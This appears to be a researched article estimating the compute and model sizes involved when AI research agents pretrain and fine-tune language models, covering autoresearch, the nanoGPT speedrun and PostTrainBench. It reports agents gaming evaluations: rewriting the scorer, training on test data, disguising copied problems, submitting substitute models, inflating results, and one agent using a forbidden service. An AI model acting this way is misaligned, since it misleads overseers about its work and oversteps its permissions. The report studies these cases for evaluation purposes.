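# The scale of models that AI research agents can train

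## What does it mean for an AI agent to train a model, and how is the job measured?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that run into the billions in most current models. During training, a program feeds the network text in short pieces (tokens), measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts each weight slightly to make them less wrong. For most of the field's history, people wrote that program, chose its settings, started it and judged the results. AI systems can now do each of these things. A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes and runs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results. In practice, it is a language model with access to a command line and some chips. If the code it runs produces new model weights or changes existing ones, the agent has trained a model.

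That definition is broad. It covers an agent that trains a toy network for five minutes on one chip, as well as a team of agents that does most of the engineering on a run that occupies a data centre for months. The claim that "an AI trained an AI" is true in both cases, so it means very little without numbers.

### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict text, using most of the training data. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems, and use tools. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and accept human oversight.

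*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the same order. Pretraining comes first. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well, then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Coding and harmlessness are therefore taught in the same stage, but with different exercises and scores, and whoever runs the stage can leave either out. An agent that takes a base model and rewards it only for working code may well produce a better coder that was never trained to refuse anything.

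The agent's starting point also matters. Training from scratch begins with random weights. Fine-tuning begins with weights that someone else has trained and continues on new data or new rewards, sometimes by a shortcut such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Post-training is fine-tuning applied to a base model. An agent that fine-tunes starts with everything the earlier training put into the weights, without spending the compute to produce it. If it starts from a released chat assistant, the model has already had some safety training, though later training can erode its effects. If the agent starts from random weights or a downloadable base model, the finished model will have no safety training unless the agent adds it.

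Whether that omission is a practical problem depends on what the finished model can do. A billion-parameter model that never learned to refuse poses little risk, because it can do little that anyone would need it to refuse. The same gap would be serious in a model that can break into company networks or act as a research agent itself. Capability depends on more than scale, but scale is the best first indicator available, so the size of these training jobs is worth measuring carefully.

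### Four quantities

Four measures of an agent's training work need to be kept separate: the size of the model, the compute used by one training job, the compute used by the whole campaign, and how much people decided along the way. People who report on this work tend to quote one number as if it covered several of these measures.

A model's size is its number of parameters. Size determines how much memory the job needs and is the figure most likely to appear in a headline, but it is a poor measure of how much training took place, because an agent can fine-tune a very large model on a few thousand examples in an afternoon.

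A training job is one run of a training program, ending in one set of weights. A campaign is all the jobs an agent runs toward one goal. A job can be much shorter than its campaign, as the benchmark PostTrainBench shows. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, the benchmark gives an agent a base model of one to four billion parameters, a single H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) and ten hours to improve the model's performance by post-training. The agent chooses the data, the method and how to divide the time. The final score averages over four base models and seven tests. The ten-hour limit covers the whole campaign for one model. If an agent tries six recipes before settling on a seventh, it divides the ten hours among seven jobs, and the job that produced the model it submits may have taken an hour or two.

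A larger budget does not necessarily mean larger training jobs either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, and this budget was 300 times the PostTrainBench allowance. But when the agents struggled to make progress, both reran near-identical training jobs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the weights). The reruns added to the total compute used but did not make the largest job any larger. Quoting 3,000 GPU-hours as the size of a model's training run would therefore overstate it, possibly by a lot.

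Compute is a poor guide to how much humans direct the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes separate measures of how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee what agents do, and how a company allocates its compute. This seems right, since the measures can change independently. If a laboratory gave agents every small experiment but had people carry out its one enormous training run, agents would be doing most of the research but very little of the training, measured by compute.

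The cases fall into three groups, according to how much people direct the agent. In some, the agent *runs alone within a fixed budget*. People set the goal, the starting materials and the limit on chips or hours, then don't intervene until the agent stops. PostTrainBench, which forbids human interaction and supplies no starter code, is a clear example, and Owen and Bye's test, InnovationEval, also belongs here. In others, the agent *runs with occasional human correction*. It still picks its own experiments, but a person sometimes checks on it, points out a mistake or restarts a stalled run. In the largest projects, *a person directs and agents do most of the work*. People choose what to train and make the expensive decisions, while agents write the code, launch the jobs and monitor them.

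In doubtful cases, the most useful question is who decided on the next training job. Checking the results afterwards does not count as directing the training. Owen and Bye found that both agents had inflated their results, and reviewers had to go through the submissions by hand, but by then the agents had already made every choice about what to train. People may still make some decisions when an agent runs alone. In InnovationEval, people picked the problem and the baseline to beat, and cut the agents off from the internet.

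### Why the rule has a 6 in it

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model there is a rule of thumb that needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens here means tokens processed, so a text that the model goes through twice counts twice.

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. Each weight multiplies an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. The other four occur in the backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. Each layer calculates how the error would change if its own weights changed, which is needed for the update, and how the error would change if its inputs changed, which the layer before it needs for the same calculation. *All the Transformer Math You Need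 to Know*, an online guide to this arithmetic, derives the operation count for both calculations as matrix products, and each takes two operations per weight per token.

The formula uses active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into blocks and do arithmetic in only a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, takes about as much computation per token to train as an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model, although the chips must still store the full trillion.

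The rule is least accurate for small models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the institute's database of AI models, works through the 2017 network that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The network had about 210 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, roughly a third too much. Most of the difference comes from the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The rule counts the table's many parameters, but the network only looks up entries in it, which takes no arithmetic. Such tables can hold a large share of the parameters in a model with a hundred million, but only a tiny share in one with a hundred billion. The rule also undercounts in some ways, because it leaves out the computation that grows with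 the length of the text the model reads at once. During reinforcement learning, it also misses the computation for generating the text the model learns from, which takes two operations per parameter per token.

By the formula, two training jobs can use the same amount of compute even when one model is forty times the size of the other. With 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, an agent could either fine-tune a model of four billion parameters on about 600 million tokens or train a model of a hundred million parameters from scratch on about 24 billion tokens.

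### From chip time to FLOP

Reports of agents' experiments often give the chips used and the hours but not the token count. For such cases, Epoch AI's documentation has a second method, which estimates training compute by multiplying the chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilization, the fraction of that peak the job reached. Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%.

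An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most common for training. At 40% utilization it does 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At that rate, five minutes allows about 10¹⁷ FLOP, the ten hours of PostTrainBench allow 1.4 × 10¹⁹, and the 3,000 hours of InnovationEval allow about 4 × 10²¹. An agent's own code may well use the chip less efficiently than a professional team's would, so it is safer to read these figures as the compute the budget allows than as the compute the agent achieved.

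By the standards of 2020, agents working alone get respectable compute budgets. Training the 2017 transformer would take about five hours on one H100, half the PostTrainBench allowance. Epoch AI illustrates the chip-time method with iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 using about 2,500 chip-days on older hardware, and estimates its training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about twice what each agent in InnovationEval had for its entire campaign.

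The budgets are tiny compared with those of current frontier training runs. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 28,000 years on a single chip, and cost $490 million.

| Budget | H100-hours | FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|
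| Five minutes on one chip | 0.08 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 4 billion |
| PostTrainBench, one model | 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 35 million |
| InnovationEval, one agent | 3,000 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | about 120,000 |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The last row is also a check on the conversion. At 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, 246 million hours would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30% below Epoch AI's figure. The two would agree at a utilization of 57%, which is a little high, but the gap is small for this kind of estimate. Epoch AI estimated the chip-hours from what is known about the earlier Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up from there. Even the most reliable grade in its database, "Confident", allows for an error of a factor of three either way, and "Speculative" allows for a factor of 31. In a survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI found several whose developers had published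 too little for any direct estimate. In such cases it can estimate the probable compute from benchmark scores.

Grok 4 is the largest known training run, but xAI released it in July 2025, and larger undisclosed runs may exist. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

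Recent evidence from Anthropic points the other way, at least for one company. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a statement in the company's December 2026 release of its loss data that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the claim covers "most" of the Claude models released during the year, so the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, it appears that a developer can reach or come close to the frontier with a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which also matters for laws that set their thresholds in FLOP. 10²⁶ FLOP is about 23,000 times the compute that an InnovationEval agent gets from its 3,000 GPU-hours.

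## How large are the models that agents train from scratch?

Agents working alone have pretrained only very small models. In most published cases, the model has 50 million to 300 million parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2. A typical training job takes five minutes to two hours of chip time, but an agent may run thousands of these jobs in one campaign. Much of the evidence comes from two public projects, autoresearch and the nanoGPT speedrun, and from people who have scaled them up.

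### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small program that lets an agent do pretraining research overnight (Karpathy, 2026). Only three of its files matter. The first prepares the data and scores the finished models, and nobody changes it. The second, train.py, contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the procedure that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). The agent may change anything in this file but may not edit the others. A person writes the third, a page of instructions in plain English.

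The agent makes one change to train.py, such as a wider network or a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The program then trains a new model from random weights for exactly five minutes on one GPU, not counting startup, and scores it on text held back from training. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

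The score is validation bits per byte. For each token in the held-back text, the model had assigned some probability *p* to the token that actually came next, and encoding that token would take −log₂ *p* bits. Improbable tokens cost more bits. Adding up the cost and dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives

bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × Σ log₂ *p*

Lower scores are better. A model that scores 1.0 could compress ordinary text to an eighth of its size, since each byte is eight bits. The score is calculated per byte because models with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their scores per token would not be comparable.

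*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on Karpathy's code and measures the model that the agent starts from, which has 50.33 million parameters. In ten minutes on an A100, an older and slower chip than the H100, the model processes 399 million tokens at 239 million FLOP each. The total is 9.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, close to the 10¹⁷ possible in five minutes on an H100. Multiplying the parameter count by six, a common estimate of training FLOP per token, gives 302 million. That is about a quarter too high, probably mostly because it counts the embedding table.

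The rules allow the agent to make the model bigger, but a bigger model completes fewer training steps in five minutes. SkyPilot, which develops an open-source tool for running jobs on cloud computers, saw this when it gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results, for less than $300. Doubling the network's width from 384 to 768 helped, but the widest version it tried ran out of time, and models with ten or more layers crashed or scored worse. The extra GPUs let the agent test a dozen ideas at once, but each job was still limited to five minutes on one GPU.

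SkyPilot's agent lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974, just under 3%. SkyPilot presents the wider network as the main discovery, although by its own figures three-quarters of the gain came from the first 200 experiments, which mostly tested training settings. Sessions on a single chip did about as well. One session published with the code lasted 10.5 hours, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, and an overnight session in March lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

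A 3% gain on a model trained for five minutes is of little use unless the same change also improves a larger model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. The larger model came from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), and autoresearch is a cut-down version of that training code. Nanochat's users compete to train a model on eight H100s in the least time that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combined score on 22 tests.

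According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent did its research on 12-layer models, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which used the same code, reports 286 million parameters at 12 layers and 1.3 billion at 24, so the gains held across more than a fourfold increase in size. Karpathy repeated the larger run five times, and the average score was comfortably above GPT-2's. But because Karpathy launched those runs, the 1.3-billion-parameter model does not count as an agent's own training job.

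In a second round, the agent added two changes to the network's design, called smear and backout, and brought the time down to 1.65 hours. Both changes already appear in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which summarizes what human competitors had found in another contest. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in that summary.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed validation loss (a measure of prediction error) as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the records.

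The company Prime Intellect gave agents a narrower version of the contest. The model, its design and the data are fixed, and competitors may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. The aim is to reach the target in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 worked on this for about two weeks on idle chips. They completed about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

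Much of that 2% improvement came from other people's work. In the first session, Claude Code got down to 3,100 steps and Codex to 3,296. They then exchanged notes, and both reached about 3,040 after a second session. By then, humans had set a better record. The final session built on the agents' earlier work, and the winning recipes included Contra-Muon, an optimizer variant that a human competitor had published during the contest. Claude Code found it largely by luck. It had stopped working, and after Prime Intellect restarted it, it downloaded the latest submissions.

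Between the first and second sessions, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check before an agent could test it, which ruled out recombining published methods. The agents produced a fair range of ideas, but none beat the baseline.

People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing, but also when an agent broke the contest rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. One important early correction came after both agents treated the starting mark of 3,500 steps as the target, although their instructions told them to keep beating each new record. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for directions, despite being told not to wait for them, and sat idle for about 22 hours of the first session. This campaign therefore counts as one that ran with occasional human correction.

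The compute per run is easy to estimate. Dividing 14,000 hours by 10,000 runs gives 1.4 hours each. An H200 does arithmetic at the same peak speed as an H100, so at 40% utilization an average run would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives a similar answer. With 524,288 tokens per step, the usual batch in nanochat at this scale, 3,000 steps process about 1.6 billion tokens:

6 × 124 million × 1.6 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

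The estimates differ by less than a factor of two. The lower one is probably more accurate, because chip time also includes starting up and scoring the model, and training code for small models often runs below 40% utilization.

The whole campaign comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, measured by chip time, which is nearly five times the compute budget of an agent in InnovationEval. That much compute could train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens in a single job, but Prime Intellect's agents used all of it on models a hundredth of that size.

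Prime Intellect's follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, removed most of the human help. It ran 18 models in 153 runs, with eight H200s per run and no internet access. Starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days. The human record was 2,600 by then, so Fable 5 had closed 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5, which had nearly kept pace with Claude Code in the first experiment, closed 8%. This comparison slightly favors the leaders, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one.

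Still, no run produced a fundamentally new method. The models tended to find the same ideas but differed in how carefully they experimented. The better ones repeated borderline results with different random seeds and retried rejected ideas after the training recipe had changed. These runs again trained a model with 124 million parameters. According to Prime Intellect, the developers' own tests of this kind were smaller still. Anthropic's used a machine without GPUs, and OpenAI's used one H100 for less than a day.

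The table below compares the size of one training job with the size of the whole campaign it belongs to. It includes a search by Meng and colleagues, whose agent looked for better ways to select training text and tested each one by training four small models for about ten minutes each. The size estimates come mainly from chip time.

| Campaign | Model size | One job (FLOP) | Whole campaign (FLOP) |
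|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, one night on one H100 | 50 million | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| Meng and colleagues, 1,200 selection methods | 125 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10²¹ |
| Prime Intellect, Fable 5's best run | 124 million | 1–2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Prime Intellect, two agents for two weeks | 124 million | 1–2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²² |

### The largest model so far

The largest model that an agent has clearly pretrained without a person directing it appears to be the 12-layer model from Karpathy's two-day session, which has 286 million parameters. That figure depends on how parameters are counted. *nanochat* describes the model as GPT-1 sized, which would put it nearer 120 million, and embedding tables probably account for most of the difference. A training run takes about five minutes on eight GPUs, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if they are H100s, which is no more compute than Prime Intellect's jobs.

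Two other cases might exceed this. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of thousands of experiments, including pretraining experiments on models of 100 million to 190 million parameters. The models are no bigger, but the experiments are much longer. For one model of 153 million parameters, each record represents an average of 117 H100-hours (about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP), roughly 80 times the chip time of a Prime Intellect run. However, a record may cover more than one training job, and it would be hard to justify crediting all of them to an agent working alone.

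The other case is an autoresearch system from a company called Recursive. *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) announced in June 2026 that the system had achieved the best results on both nanochat and the nanoGPT speedrun. Matching GPT-2 in nanochat takes a model of roughly 1.3 billion parameters. If Recursive's system launched those training jobs itself, the largest model an agent has trained from scratch is more than four times larger than Karpathy's session suggests.

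The largest model that an agent has pretrained alone has at least a few hundred million parameters. It may be larger, since companies have little reason to publish everything their agents train. Training a larger model also takes little extra skill. In nanochat, one number sets the depth of the network and the program calculates the other settings, so an agent that can start a 12-layer job can start a 24-layer one. The 24-layer job takes about two hours on eight H100s and costs about $48, and some agent has probably run one. Agents have also been involved in much larger pretraining runs, such as Mirendil-Base, but people directed those.

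### Why the models are small, and when the results carry over

People give agents small models mainly because agents learn by experimenting, and small models let them run more experiments. By the formula, training a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens takes 100 times as much compute. With the compute used for Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs, its agents could have run about 100 jobs at that scale. They would have learned less than that number suggests, because results vary slightly when the same recipe is run with different random seeds. In Prime Intellect's follow-up, an agent had to train a recipe eight times before it could claim a record.

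Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off between trying more candidates and training each one longer. They gave each search 20 GPU-hours to find the smallest model that met a loose quality standard, and varied how long each candidate trained. The search that trained each candidate for 20 minutes had time for 60 candidates and found the smallest model. Searches with longer training runs produced models that predicted text better but had more parameters.

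Karpathy plans to improve larger models by having many agents tune small ones and then, as Kahn quotes him, "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales." The training code of a frontier model is vastly longer than autoresearch's 630 lines, but Karpathy regards the rest as "just engineering". The plan works only if the ideas that win in small models also tend to win in large ones. They sometimes do. A person introduced the optimizer Muon in the third record of the nanoGPT speedrun, and it was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. But METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from what matters above 100 billion. It cites research finding that the biggest efficiency gains come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale, and a contest on small models cannot identify them.

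Changing the length of training can reverse a result. SkyPilot's agent had both H100s and H200s, and the H200s completed about 9% more steps in five minutes. One setting for the final learning rate sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s. Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they took programs that agents had developed in ten-minute jobs and ran them for an hour. After 30 minutes, one of these programs had reached a score that the original program needed about 48 minutes to match. But the agent's version had reached its minimum learning rate at around 27 minutes, so it improved slowly after that. The original overtook it at about 51 minutes and finished well ahead.

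The ideas from short jobs carried over to longer ones better than the finished programs did. Chen and colleagues gave an agent the collected discoveries and let it search again with one-hour jobs. It produced a model of the same size that scored 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the original (lower is better). This suggests that agents can reuse what they learn from short jobs if they get some compute to adapt it, so larger jobs would take more compute than running the winning recipe once.

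Model size can change the best settings too. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment of the weights, on a 12-layer model. A 26-layer model worked better with a batch twice as large. In SkyPilot's five-minute jobs, halving the batch size was one of the early improvements because it allowed more adjustments before time ran out. An agent that applied that finding to a large model would be changing the batch size in the wrong direction.

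Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic and blame many of the failures on poor tuning. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A good idea can therefore look bad in a small model just because the learning rate is wrong for it. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they found no reliable relationship between size and loss. With 256 combinations, the relationship was clear and accurately predicted the loss of larger models. They warn that small errors still compound when researchers extrapolate exact losses, so they trust small models more for questions such as which of two designs gets better with size.

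Prime Intellect's agents often made the mistake described in this research: they tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. In principle this should be easy to fix, since trying 256 combinations is tedious for a person but not for an agent, and the models take little compute to train.

Lourie and colleagues expect research on training data to need different methods, and the search by Meng and colleagues is an example. Their agent chose its selection methods using models of 125 million parameters, and Meng and colleagues then tested the best two on models of up to 1.3 billion. At sizes up to 897 million, at least one of the two predicted text slightly better than a model trained on randomly chosen documents. At 1.3 billion the advantage disappeared: both methods scored about 0.706 bits per byte, against 0.7055 for random selection. The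 better method still had a higher CORE score, 0.273 against 0.261, and Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that it transfers. That evidence is thin, because when Karpathy trained the same 24-layer nanochat model seven times without changing anything, the CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, a wider spread than the reported gain.

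## How large are the models that agents fine-tune in tests?

Agents fine-tune much larger models than they pretrain from scratch. In PostTrainBench, the standard test, the models have 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, at least six times as many as the largest model an agent has clearly pretrained alone. Anthropic has since let agents fine-tune open-weight models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, as well as an early checkpoint of its own Claude Opus 4.8. The training jobs have hardly grown, though. Most of the jobs whose length is known take between half an hour and two hours on one chip, which is about as much compute as Prime Intellect's agents used on models of 124 million parameters.

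### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, giving each agent 28 assignments. The models are Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes (1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters), Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion). All are small enough to fine-tune on one H100. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, Python programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly written software command).

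The agent can search the internet during its ten hours, and it has to find or write all its training data. It may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model.

The overall score is a weighted average, with each benchmark weighted in proportion to

1 / (score of the maker's post-trained model − score of the base model)

Benchmarks where professional post-training raised scores only a little therefore carry more weight. A point on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, counts three times as much as a point on BFCL, a function-calling test.

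In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without further training, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%.

The agents' gain over the base models overstates how much the agents taught them, because base models often lose points only for giving a correct answer in the wrong format. The smaller Qwen3 scored 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing would get 25%. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the base models' average rose to 18.1%. Only five of the 22 combinations of model and agent software they tested beat that average. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach around 30% mostly by teaching format and instruction-following, and that going much further will take reinforcement learning or training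 on the outputs of stronger models.

In three cases an agent beat the model's maker. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent's version of SmolLM3 reached 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, although Hugging Face had specifically trained its version to use tools. In the third case, an agent's version of Gemma 3 scored 33% on GPQA against 31% for Google's, but a two-point gap on a 448-question test could easily be chance.

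The jobs in these campaigns are short. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe step by step, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3's programming. The agent started with 203,178 training examples, but the job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a job. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more on 30,000 examples, and the resulting model scored 37.3% on a test where the base model had scored zero. At 40% utilization, 48 minutes on an H100 is about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the ten-hour limit allows.

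Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, and Opus 4.5 gained little after five. Rank and colleagues dropped an experiment that offered 20 hours because agents often stopped before ten. Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks.

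### How agents cheat, and what it costs them

In early trials, a Codex agent rewrote the scoring software to raise its score, and Claude downloaded a finished chat model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added a judge, another AI agent that reads the code from each run. If the judge finds a substituted model or test data in the training set, the run gets the base model's score. The penalty is mild, because an agent that made no honest progress would get that score anyway.

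Agents also cheated in a later batch of runs, where the judge raised 23 flags for training on test material across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the entire GPQA test and repeated it ten times so that the model would memorize it. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test into its training data and once renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the health benchmark and wrote training data to match them. In another run, Kimi K2.5's own training attempts had produced only garbage, so it submitted Alibaba's finished chat model and noted this in a code comment.

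Some violations look more like carelessness or forgetting. The BFCL test questions sit in a data file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that scored 89% on function calling, repeatedly trained on them. That score presumably comes from a run that the judge cleared, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can wrongly clear or wrongly flag a run. In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. At around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

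They also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, since the top scorer, Opus 4.6, was flagged 12 times in 84 runs. The evidence is mixed, because the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was never flagged, and Kimi K2.5 cheated in the most varied ways but scored only 10.3%.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

On version 1.1 of the benchmark, the best general-purpose agent is Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, with 36.2%. Claude Code follows with 32.9% using Opus 4.8 and 32.0% using the Chinese model Kimi K3. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, reports 39.0% for a specialized system using GLM-5.2, which scores 31.7% in Claude Code. The system chooses candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time to see which changes help. In eight months, the gap between the best agent's score and the makers' has shrunk from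 28 points to 12.

| Benchmark | Base models | Opus 4.6, March | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
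| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Agents now beat the makers' average on function calling and come fairly close in science, arithmetic and programming, but they remain far behind in creative writing and competition mathematics. The comparison excludes Fable 5, which did best in Prime Intellect's follow-up, so agents can probably score higher than 39%. Scores rose on the same four small models, which is evidence of better methods, not larger training jobs.

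### Better tools and better searches

An agent can also improve without a better underlying model. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, found that strong agents with only a command line still made basic errors, such as formatting conversations incorrectly in the training data. They turned the working habits of experienced engineers into four sets of tools and rules:

- **Data:** the agent checks how the benchmark presents its questions before it builds a dataset, then screens the examples for errors, duplicates and leaked test material.
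- **Training:** it uses one established training program, and does a small trial before each full job.
- **Evaluation:** it runs the real test, reads 15 random answers and decides whether each type of failure comes from the data, the training or the prompt format.
- **Planning and logging:** it records every job and uses the record to set the goal of the next one.

With these tools, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.21 to 26.94, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.13 to 19.58. The tools depend on each other. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6 with all the tools, 26.7 with none, and 20.2 when Yu and colleagues removed only the training tools.

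These runs used an H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which has more memory than an H100 but roughly a seventh of its arithmetic speed. Ten hours on an H20 allow only about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but GPT-5.4 without the tools still scored 23.2, slightly more than the 20.2 that Rank and colleagues measured on an H100. The difference may be due to luck or details of the set-up, but having far less compute evidently did little harm. At this scale, an agent's choices seem to matter more than the amount of compute it has.

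Shanghai AI Laboratory's system puts its effort into deciding which experiment to run next. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, divided the work between a Researcher agent, which reads papers, plans experiments and analyses results, and an Executor agent, which writes the code and runs it on a GPU cluster. The system arranges its experiments as a tree, in which each new round branches off from an earlier one. It extends the round *v* with the highest value of

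Q / N + c × √(ln N_parent / N)

where Q is the total reward that the search has collected through *v*, N is the number of times it has visited *v*, and N_parent is the same count for the round that *v* branched off from. The first term favors branches that have scored well, the second favors branches that the system has barely explored, and the constant c sets the balance. Each plan usually includes three to five training jobs with slightly different settings, which run in parallel, and the best result counts as the reward.

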